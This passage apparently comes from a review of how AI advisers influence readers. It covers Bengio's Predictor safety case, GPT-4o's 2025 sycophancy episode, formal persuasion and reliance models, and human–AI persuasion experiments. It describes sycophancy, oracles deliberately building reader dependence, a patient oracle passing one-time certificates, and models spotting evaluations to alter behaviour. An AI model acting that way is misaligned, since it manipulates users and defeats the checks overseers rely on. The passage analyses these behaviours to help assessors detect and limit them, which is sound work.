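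The guardrail goes beyond an incentive property because it concerns what readers do with an answer. But it needs a good prediction of their behaviour, which nobody can get from the training rule alone. A refusal also gives the reader information. Steps that could never produce a toxin would pose little danger, so a reader who gets "noprediction" has reason to think the steps might work.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They consider harms that would not come about by chance, which a Predictor could cause only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare among all possible ones and that training does not directly favour them. The result therefore depends on how rare these Predictors are and on whether training favours them by accident.

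The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the training data, which may differ from the real danger. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem would not cover the deaths from compound 417, because the assistant's data included nothing about addiction and the assistant was not trying to hurt anyone. Bengio and colleagues have specified what sorting the training data must achieve but have not provided an algorithm for it.

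LawZero called the work a formal safety case when it announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Ordinary business practice could also undermine the approach. If a company kept whichever version its customers liked best, it would be choosing Predictors by their consequences. Even adding each year's events to the dataset could bring back the effects of earlier predictions, much as retraining did with the 26 companies.

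### Training on readers' approval

Today's chat models have nearly the opposite incentive. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a program to predict which answer people prefer, then train the model to give answers that the program scores highly. They also use other rewards, such as for code that passes tests. Bengio and colleagues note that training on preferences explicitly rewards answers for their effects on the people who judge them. One result is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

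On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

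OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

Training can make flattering answers more common just by rewarding them more often, and nothing in this episode suggests that GPT-4o had a plan to influence anyone. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But users' liking for the update counted in its favour, which shows why approval is a poor test of a model that learns from approval.

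The laboratory could make the same mistake if its chemists rated each recommendation as soon as it appeared. They might rate familiar compounds higher, and the assistant would learn to recommend those. Rewarding the assistant for the test results would be better, but it could still gain by persuading the chemists, because a chemist who believes in a compound may repeat a failed experiment until it works.

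### How to tell that the property has failed

An assessor should first look for every way in which readers' reactions could affect the system's rewards, its training data or the choice of the next version. The places to check include ratings, saved conversations, customers' renewals and the meetings where developers decide which version to keep. If the guarantee requires that no such connection exists, finding one shows that the guarantee no longer holds, even if the system's answers still look good. An isolation proof can help rule out connections inside the machine, but not those that run through developers' decisions.

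For a counterfactual oracle, the assessor can compare the accuracy of hidden and published forecasts. Where readers react to forecasts, a working oracle should be more accurate when its forecast stays hidden. If it is more accurate after publication, like the retrained oracle in the table, it has probably been learning from readers' reactions. The laboratory can repeat this check as long as it still hides some forecasts at random.

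Paired questions can reveal whether a system is trying to please. The assessor gives the assistant the same test results twice and adds to one copy that the chemist hopes compound 417 will win. If this changes the recommendation more often than repeating the identical question does, the assistant is responding to the chemist's wishes. By the same arithmetic as for the AI-box games, the assessor would need about 300 pairs without a change to put the rate below 1% for similar questions. Such a test might have caught the fault that OpenAI's checks missed.

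The direction of a Predictor's mistakes about harm also matters. Ordinary mistakes can occur on any question, and some should overestimate the danger. An assessor should worry if a Predictor keeps underestimating harm on the very questions where releasing the answer could cause harm. Serious harms are rare, so the assessor would probably have to test for this with past cases that the developers had left out of the training data.

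The internal belief that Cohen and colleagues worry about is harder to find, because BoMAI would behave normally as long as nobody tampered with the memory. If the assessor could examine a practical version's world-model, one test would be to check what reward it predicts when somebody changes the stored number after the episode. If the prediction followed the changed number, the world-model would not be benign.

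A system might recognise these tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. The tests also examine only the system, so their results could stay the same even if the chemists began to follow the screen without question.

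## Model how a reader responds and comes to rely on advice

A theorem about how a chemist responds to the screen needs a mathematical description of the chemist. Economists usually describe an ideal reader who knows how an adviser chooses his messages and draws the correct conclusions from them. A model from August 2026 instead describes a reader who follows advice out of habit, more and more often, without considering what it implies.

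### An ideal reader

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how far a self-interested adviser can sway a reader who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

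With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The investigation that works best for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people get that result. The judge can work this out, so when she reads "guilty" she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 people, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

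The judge is no worse off by her own standard. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The harm falls on the 30 innocent people she convicts, who never saw the prosecutor's report and had no say in it.

A rule about averages keeps the prosecutor from doing even better. For an ideal reader,

average belief after reading = belief before reading.

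The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages out at the 30% she started with. Let p be the reader's belief beforehand and t the belief at which she acts. Then

P(her belief reaches t) ≤ p / t.

Her belief cannot be negative, so if it reached t more often than p/t of the time, its average would exceed p. The prosecutor reaches this limit exactly, at 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

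This limit on persuasion applies to messages of any length. Suppose a gatekeeper in an AI-box game starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that releasing the AI is right, and would open the box only if at least 90% sure. An ideal reader in his position would open it in at most about one game in 90. Several of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers released the AI, so either they started out less certain that release was wrong or they did not reason like ideal readers. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser who can lie or conceal evidence gains no more from an ideal reader than an adviser who must report honestly.

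Shortening the messages does not tighten the limit for a single decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever an adviser can achieve with elaborate messages, he can also achieve with messages that only name an action, which the ideal reader will follow every time. The prosecutor, for example, needs only one bit. A screen that shows only a compound number would therefore leave the adviser as much influence over the choice of compound as a screen full of reasons.

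An adviser's influence depends on how the reader's actions vary with her beliefs. The judge switches from acquittal to conviction when she thinks guilt is 50% likely, and the prosecutor exploits that switch. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, describe a bureaucrat whose effort rises with his confidence in a policy, but by less and less, so encouraging results raise his effort less than discouraging ones lower it. If he and the politician who wants him to work harder start with the same beliefs, no policy experiment she runs can raise his average effort. A chemist who either makes a compound or doesn't is more like the judge.

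### Fewer messages than decisions

Short messages do restrict an adviser who has many decisions to influence and too few messages for them. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) imagine a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible, though only half are good. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and costs them 7 if it is bad, so they approve only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. If the firm can send a message for every project, it can win approval for (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7 of them, or 57%.

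Suppose the firm can send only one two-valued message for every two projects. Presenting half of its projects and dropping the rest would halve the approvals. The firm does better by grouping projects in pairs and sending "good" whenever both are good, one time in six when only one is good, and never when both are bad. An investor who reads "good" is 7/8 sure that each project is good and approves both. With many projects, the firm can make each message depend on all of them.

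Le Treust and Tomala calculate the most that this can achieve. Let λ be the share of projects the investors approve, q their belief about the others, and k the number of bits the firm can send per project. The limit solves

1/2 = λ × 7/8 + (1 − λ) × q

1 − k = λ × H(7/8) + (1 − λ) × H(q),

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first equation is the rule about average beliefs. The second holds because each project starts with one bit of uncertainty and the firm can remove only k of it.

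| Two-valued messages available | How the firm uses them | Projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One per project | A separate message for each | 57% |
| One for every two projects | Presents half and drops the rest | 29% |
| One for every two projects | One message per pair | 33% |
| One for every two projects | Ties a large number together | Up to 52% |
| One for every ten projects | Ties a large number together | Up to 18% |

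The last row comes from putting k = 0.1 into the same equations. Capacity is a property of the interface, and here it limits persuasion only gradually. Halving the number of messages reduces the firm's approvals by about a tenth. The sealed assistant has a compound number to send for every choice of compound, so this limit does not restrict it.

### What the ideal reader gains

The judge learned something from the prosecutor but reached no more correct verdicts. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, asked how much an ideal reader can gain from an AI system that pursues its own ends. Their reader guesses a string of n bits and scores a point for each correct guess. The system knows the string and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. If she would score R₀ on average without any help, and the system chooses whatever messages serve it best, they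 prove that her average score R satisfies

R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

She can always score at least n/2 alone, so the system's help can raise her score by at most half.

The proof relies on the two aims conflicting when the true bit is 0, since the reader cannot both guess it correctly and give the system the 1 it wants. The system can get many 1s by showing the true string beside a decoy drawn from the same distribution, without revealing which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, the reader thinks a 1 is at least as likely as a 0 and can guess 1. If a system gets at least as many 1s as this method would, that limits how many points the reader can score.

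If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, just as the judge gained nothing with her single verdict. Links between the bits help her, because the system can't mislead her about one without revealing something about the others. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-bit example, where an honest adviser would give the reader all six bits, she scores 3.1 alone and 3.9 with the system's help, while guessing 1 five times out of six.

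This only limits how much the reader can benefit, so it does not protect against harm. An ideal reader does not need protection herself, because on average she does at least as well as if she had ignored the messages. That is not guaranteed for the people affected by her guesses, or for readers who are less than ideal.

### What the ideal reader has to know

The judge can defend herself only because she knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. If she wrongly believed that it never accused an innocent person, she would convict on every report of "guilty", and a prosecutor could design an investigation that reported "guilty" for all 100 defendants. The chemists are closer to the position of this mistaken judge, since they do not know how the assistant selects what to show them, and its developers may not know either. An ideal chemist could assign a probability to each way the assistant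 might work. The limit p/t would then hold on average over those possibilities, but it could fail badly for the assistant she actually has.

The judge's starting belief also has to be right. If she thinks 30% of defendants are guilty but the true figure is 60%, the same investigation produces a "guilty" result for 77% of defendants, and she convicts everyone in that group.

Economists know that their models of persuasion assume a lot about the reader. Little (2023), an overview of formal approaches to persuasion, considers only readers who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. Robertson relaxes a different assumption by modelling a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor still gains even if the judge's aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it.

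The definition of persuasion also leaves out some of the ways an oracle can influence a reader. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes informing people from changing their incentives and from making something easier to do. An oracle's answer can do all three, since it can inform a chemist about compound 417, threaten her, or give her a recipe she could not have found herself. The rule about average beliefs covers only influence through information.

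### A reader whose habits change

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models a long relationship between an oracle and one person. In his example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has grown used to not overruling the advice.

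Let x_t be the state of the reader's task in round t, m_t the oracle's message, and ε_t her reliance, the share of her decisions that follow the advice. The next state is drawn from

x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t).

T₀ gives the probabilities if she does what she would have done anyway, and D gives them if she does as the message directs. Her reliance then changes according to

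ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t) (1 − ε_t).

Here η(m_t) is the rate at which the message builds reliance, which Oberman calls cultivation. It applies only to the share of decisions that she still makes herself. Reliance fades at the decay rate δ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every message builds reliance at a rate of 0.1 and that reliance decays at a rate of 0.02. Starting from zero, reliance is 10% after one round and 0.98 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18.8% after two.

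| Rounds | Reliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 77% |
| In the long run | 83% |

Long-run reliance is η/(η + δ) = 0.1/0.12, where growth and decay balance. If the oracle stopped building reliance, decay would halve it in about 34 rounds.

A message can build reliance without changing what the reader does that day. If the assistant is friendly and flattering when it recommends the compound a chemist was already about to make, her choice stays the same, but she becomes more likely to follow the next recommendation. An assessor who checks only whether each message changes her immediate behaviour would miss this added reliance.

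### When building reliance pays

Designers of counterfactual oracles and BoMAI try to remove a system's reasons for influencing readers. Oberman calculates when an oracle rewarded for approval has a reason to build reliance. In each round, the oracle can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the reader more dependent. The second lowers immediate approval by c, but each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round, because a reader who has stopped second-guessing the oracle rates the same answers more highly.

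The oracle discounts later rewards, counting a reward one round away at γ times its value now, with γ between 0 and 1. From zero reliance, one cultivating message raises reliance by η, and the later approval is worth

γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Cultivation pays when this exceeds c, which happens when

γ > γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Below the threshold, the best policy is to answer helpfully forever. Above it, an oracle whose reader's reliance does not decay should cultivate at once, then stop when reliance reaches

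1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no decay, γ* is 0.5. An oracle with γ = 0.45 never cultivates. With γ = 0.55 it cultivates for two rounds, which takes reliance to 19%, and then gives only helpful answers. With γ = 0.9 it stops cultivating when reliance reaches about 89%, and with γ = 0.99 at about 99%. The oracle's reward is the same in each case and only the weight it places on later rounds differs, so testing it in short conversations might not show what it would do in long ones.

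Short sessions can remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. In Oberman's example, cultivating lowers the oracle's reward by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to reliance, α is 1, γ is 0.95, and reliance returns to zero after each session. In a fifteen-round session, cultivating in the first round raises approval in the fourteen later rounds, for a discounted gain of about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, so the best oracle cultivates in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

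The switch is exact, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the sixteen-round session, cultivating reliance is worthwhile only in the first round, so reliance reaches 1%. If the relationship had no end, the same oracle would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and stop when it reached about 47%.

All these results assume that reliant readers give higher ratings. If α were zero, the oracle would gain nothing from reliance and would give up nothing to build it. Developers could therefore avoid the problem by rewarding something other than approval that reliance does not also raise.

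### One-time certificates, caps and resets

Suppose an assessor visits the laboratory on the day it installs the assistant, finds that the chemists ignore the screen, and certifies that the assistant has almost no influence. Oberman considers such a certificate together with a rule that no message may change the probabilities of a reader's actions and their results by more than her current reliance. Every message obeys this rule because, in the first equation, a message affects only the share ε_t of her behaviour, so messages would still obey it if her reliance had risen to 90%.

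Oberman proves that such a certificate cannot guarantee any limit on the loss short of total loss. A patient enough oracle can start with a reader who ignores its advice, pass every check and eventually exceed any such limit the assessor names. This is a limited objection to testing in general. The check passes because the permitted influence rises along with reliance, so an assessor who came back every month and compared reliance with the level on the certificate would notice the change. Oberman's analysis does not cover safeguards that adapt in this way.

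Oberman measures the loss by the value the reader can still guarantee herself if she chooses without using the messages and the oracle sends whichever messages are worst for her. Each round is worth between 0 and 1 to her. The guarantee falls as her reliance grows, provided the oracle can recommend anything she might have done herself. Even an oracle that always recommends what she would have chosen lowers the guarantee, because she could not resist if it changed its behaviour. Oberman records the good advice separately, as a credit. His guarantee is a sensible measure of exposure to a hostile oracle, but a laboratory that wants its chemists to follow good advice will have to accept some loss by this measure.

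A cap keeps reliance below some fixed level, ε̄, whatever happens in the conversation. A reader who keeps to her own best plan then loses at most

ε̄ / (1 − γ)².

In each round, the messages redirect the reader with probability at most ε̄. One redirection can spoil everything that follows, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). Summing over all rounds gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With a cap of 1% and γ = 0.99, the limit on the reader's loss is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Her whole future is worth at most 1/0.01 = 100, so the theorem allows her to lose everything. Only a cap well below 1 − γ gives useful protection. A cap of 0.1%, for example, would limit the loss to 10.

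The formula is pessimistic, but even low reliance can do great damage when mistakes are permanent. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. Suppose the laboratory has one irreplaceable cell culture, and every day the screen recommends destroying it and a chemist complies 1% of the time. There is a 63% chance that the culture is destroyed within 100 days, and lowering the cap afterwards would not bring it back. By Oberman's formula for this case, the expected loss with γ = 0.99 is about 50 out of 100.

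The laboratory could enforce one cap without knowing anything about its chemists by keeping the screen blank on four randomly chosen days in five. At most a fifth of their daily choices could then follow that day's advice, but the assistant would raise the success rate by 3 percentage points instead of 15. Chemists could also get round the cap by reusing old recommendations on blank days, and a single recommendation could still commit the spring's budget. Oberman warns that any people who enforce a cap may also use the system, and their own reliance could lead them to relax it.

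A reset returns reliance to a low level after a fixed number of rounds. Wiping the assistant's memory, which is how Oberman describes the reset, would not change the chemist's habits. To reset those, the laboratory would have to bring in a new chemist or wait. With a decay rate of 0.02, reliance takes about 200 rounds without cultivation to fall from 60% to 1%. Ending the system's rewards with each session, as BoMAI's designers do, can remove the incentive to cultivate reliance without resetting the reader, but her existing reliance would remain.

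A reset also doesn't prevent influence within a session. At a growth rate of 0.1, reliance can reach 77% by the last of fifteen rounds. A cap limits reliance but, unlike a reset, leaves the oracle with a reason to push it up to the cap. The laboratory might therefore want both, though neither would reverse harm already done.

### What the habit model leaves out

Oberman's reader either obeys a message or acts as if she had never seen it. His model excludes readers who draw their own conclusions from a message, such as a driver who is told to turn left, infers that there is traffic ahead, and chooses a third route. The ideal reader uses every message this way. Oberman shows that his upper limits on the loss still hold for a reader who makes the best possible use of what she reads, since she could always ignore it. They are not guaranteed to hold for a chemist who reads a false reason, believes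 it, and makes a bad plan of her own.

Oberman's model also assumes that the reader's wishes stay fixed. A chemist who at first wanted safe painkillers might, after a year of quick successes, care mostly about quick successes. She would then steer her own work towards them even on days when she ignored the advice on her screen. Oberman leaves such changes for future work, so his theorems cover advice-following but only part of persuasion.

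Oberman also treats the reader's unaided ability as fixed, so his results don't account for any skill she loses through dependence. A reset would make a chemist choose for herself again, but it wouldn't restore her ability to choose well. Skills can fade even if the oracle has no goal of being relied on.

The model may also be too pessimistic. To cover the worst case, Oberman deliberately assumes that reliance grows with cultivation whether the advice is good or bad. Real chemists would probably trust the screen less after a few failed compounds. The equations cannot be used to determine how quickly people would lose trust, or whether they would notice a rare or slow harm at all.

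### The same screen with different readers

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove limits on how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goals. They note that limits proved for a modelled person apply to the actual person only as far as the model is accurate. The theorems about judges, investors and reliant readers also apply to actual people only as far as their models are accurate.

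Suppose two laboratories install identical assistants that show identical messages. In the first, the messages build reliance at 0.1 per round, the rate used above. In the second, where the chemists have learned to be wary, the rate is 0.001. Reliance decays at 0.02 in both. The first group's reliance tends to 83% and the second group's to about 5%, a difference that an engineer could not detect by inspecting the assistants.

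A theorem that includes the reader is therefore about both the interface and the reader. The ratio bound does not require a model of the reader, but it applies only when both sides of the comparison have the same readers in the same circumstances. Oberman's limits require values for growth and decay, and the limit for an ideal reader requires her starting belief and the belief at which she acts. The laboratory can get these values only by observing its chemists.

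## Measure persuasion and advice-following in real readers

The laboratory could begin measuring its chemists' reliance with a notebook. Each morning a chemist writes down the compound she would make without help, then looks at the recommendation on the screen. Suppose that over 100 days her own choice matches the recommendation 10 times, and she switches to the recommended compound on 45 of the other 90 days. She has made the recommended compound on 55 days, but the recommendation changed her choice on only 45 of them, so counting all 55 would overstate its influence.

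Writing down a choice may make her less willing to change it, so the laboratory should skip the notebook on randomly chosen days and check whether she then follows the advice on the screen more often. Leaving the screen blank on random days would also let the laboratory compare successes and accidents with and without advice.

### Design a test

The readers in a test should resemble the people who will use the system, both in what they know and in what they stand to lose. Most persuasion researchers recruit paid participants online, who are plentiful and cheap. These participants can show whether an interface feature affects persuasion, but they are a poor guide to how often a chemist with twenty years of lab experience will be persuaded.

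The right comparison depends on the question. To find out what a system adds, researchers compare its readers with people who use no AI, or who chat with one about something neutral. Comparing the system with a human expert shows how its influence differs from the influence people already accept from each other, and comparing it with static text shows whether conversation matters. To test whether a restriction works, a designer needs to compare the system with a copy that has the restriction. Researchers should always assign participants at random, because people who choose to consult an AI may already be more willing to follow it.

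The outcome measured can be a belief, a choice, money or an action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures belief and behaviour separately, and it counts two kinds of belief change. People who are neutral or already agree with the system can become more convinced, and people who disagree can switch sides. An average over everyone could hide a few complete reversals among many small shifts. The paper also measures how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. In one experiment, on supplements, the researchers invented all the products, so nobody could take one on a chatbot's advice.

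The number of readers matters too. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Repeated decisions by the same person count for less. Twelve chemists who use the assistant for 250 days make 3,000 decisions, but these are worth only about

3,000 / (1 + (250 − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same chemist. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 116.

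A follow-up weeks or months later can show whether an effect lasts. It is reliable only if most participants return and those who drop out are similar across groups.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with competitive debaters and people who argue professionally. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

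| Human persuaders | Number | Shift beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

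Without restrictions, the AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and imposed a similar delay, it did no better than the debaters. This is the best evidence that restricting an interface can weaken persuasion.

The restricted AI still moved people nearly 10 points further than the control conversation did, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AI. Shortening its messages by four-fifths and slowing it down removed only about 30% of the effect. Le Treust and Tomala's model of investors likewise predicts that influence falls gradually as a sender's capacity shrinks. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so a designer can't tell which one mattered.

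In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring for a system that people consult once, but the chemists consult their assistant every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

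The humans in these experiments had disadvantages they might not have elsewhere. They talked to strangers, only by text, and could not paste in prepared answers. A colleague a chemist has trusted for years might do better than a debating champion. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid surveys, although the AI's lead held in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined.

### Facts, true and false

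The AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it provides. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked the change in attitudes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 19 models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues and gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling them to appeal to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

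The researchers also checked 466,769 of the claims, mostly by machine, and rated 81% accurate. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. Accuracy may fall because a model that looks for as many supporting facts as possible runs out of true ones.

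In the experiments with debaters, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. Someone who wants accurate answers from an oracle therefore cannot rely on its readers to reject the false ones.

Elections are a harder test because many voters have already decided. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Chatting with the pro-Harris AI for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

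The chatbots in this study were also factually unreliable. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), they add that this happened despite explicit instructions to remain truthful. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to people who meet such a system without warning.

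### Quiz takers and paid persuaders

Political opinions cannot be scored as right or wrong, so those experiments cannot show whether persuasion leaves people better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. A random draw decided whether that answer was right or wrong. The first experiment had 1,242 participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

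| Quiz takers' partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| Claude | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. The same model on the same chat screen raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it promoted correct answers and lowered it by 15 when it promoted wrong ones. A limit on message length would apply equally to both.

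The solo group also helps avoid overestimating how much people relied on Claude. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, but most of them would have chosen it anyway.

Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Claude began about 13 points ahead of them and lost about one point per question, mainly when arguing for wrong answers. People followed it 73% of the time before they recognized one of its answers as wrong, and 60% afterwards.

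This is some evidence that real readers lose trust after bad advice, whereas reliance in Oberman's model grows whether the advice is good or bad. But the quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them, and it did so on about half the questions. Readers would have much less chance to learn to distrust an assistant that gave bad advice once a year.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, which did not differ significantly from human persuaders in persuasiveness overall but was better at promoting wrong answers. The comparison is weak because the human results came from the first experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies find models match or beat human communicators, that others find they do worse, and that differences in context explain much of the variation.

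### From belief to action

Readers can act without changing their minds, so advice-following needs its own tests. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. To count as a signatory, a person had to leave the survey, enter a name and email address on another website, and click to sign. Two experiments with 14,779 people compared these conversations with ones on a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

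The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16 points, compared with 24 for a combination of all the strategies. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already had.

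Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Still, an assessor should not assume that a system that barely changes beliefs will also have little effect on actions.

This also casts doubt on how much the limit on message length would help. The limit seems to have worked by reducing the number of facts the AI gave, and facts did little to increase petition signing. The researchers tested the limit only on attitudes, so nobody knows whether the restricted AI would have collected fewer signatures.

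The fourth experiment with human persuaders measured donations and gave similar results. In it, 18 canvassers competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. They came from a firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

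People's choices also depend on how options are presented. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and the share who picked a sponsored title ranged from 22% to 61% across five ways of presenting the books. Random choice would have led to a share of 20%.

### Which restrictions weaken persuasion

A designer could make an AI less persuasive by replacing conversation with a single page of text, but most of the effect would probably remain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 707 issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The fixed message still moved people about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written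 messages changed opinions, in experiments with 4,829 people.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The difference in the larger study was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

Babcock and colleagues advised designers to withhold information about the staff from a contained system. Tailoring messages to individuals helps only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this. Across the 707 issues, giving models personal information added an average of 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. On this evidence, withholding personal information would do little to limit political persuasion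 by the models tested, though it might do more to limit advice-following.

Labels have also had little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers by nearly 10 points on average, and labeling the author as an AI rather than a human made no significant difference. About 95% of the readers who saw a label believed it. However, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human.

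Telling readers about a system's motives may help more than telling them that an AI wrote the text. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. The chemists already know that an AI writes their recommendations, so an AI label would give them no new information, but a warning that the AI recommends the supplier's own products might.

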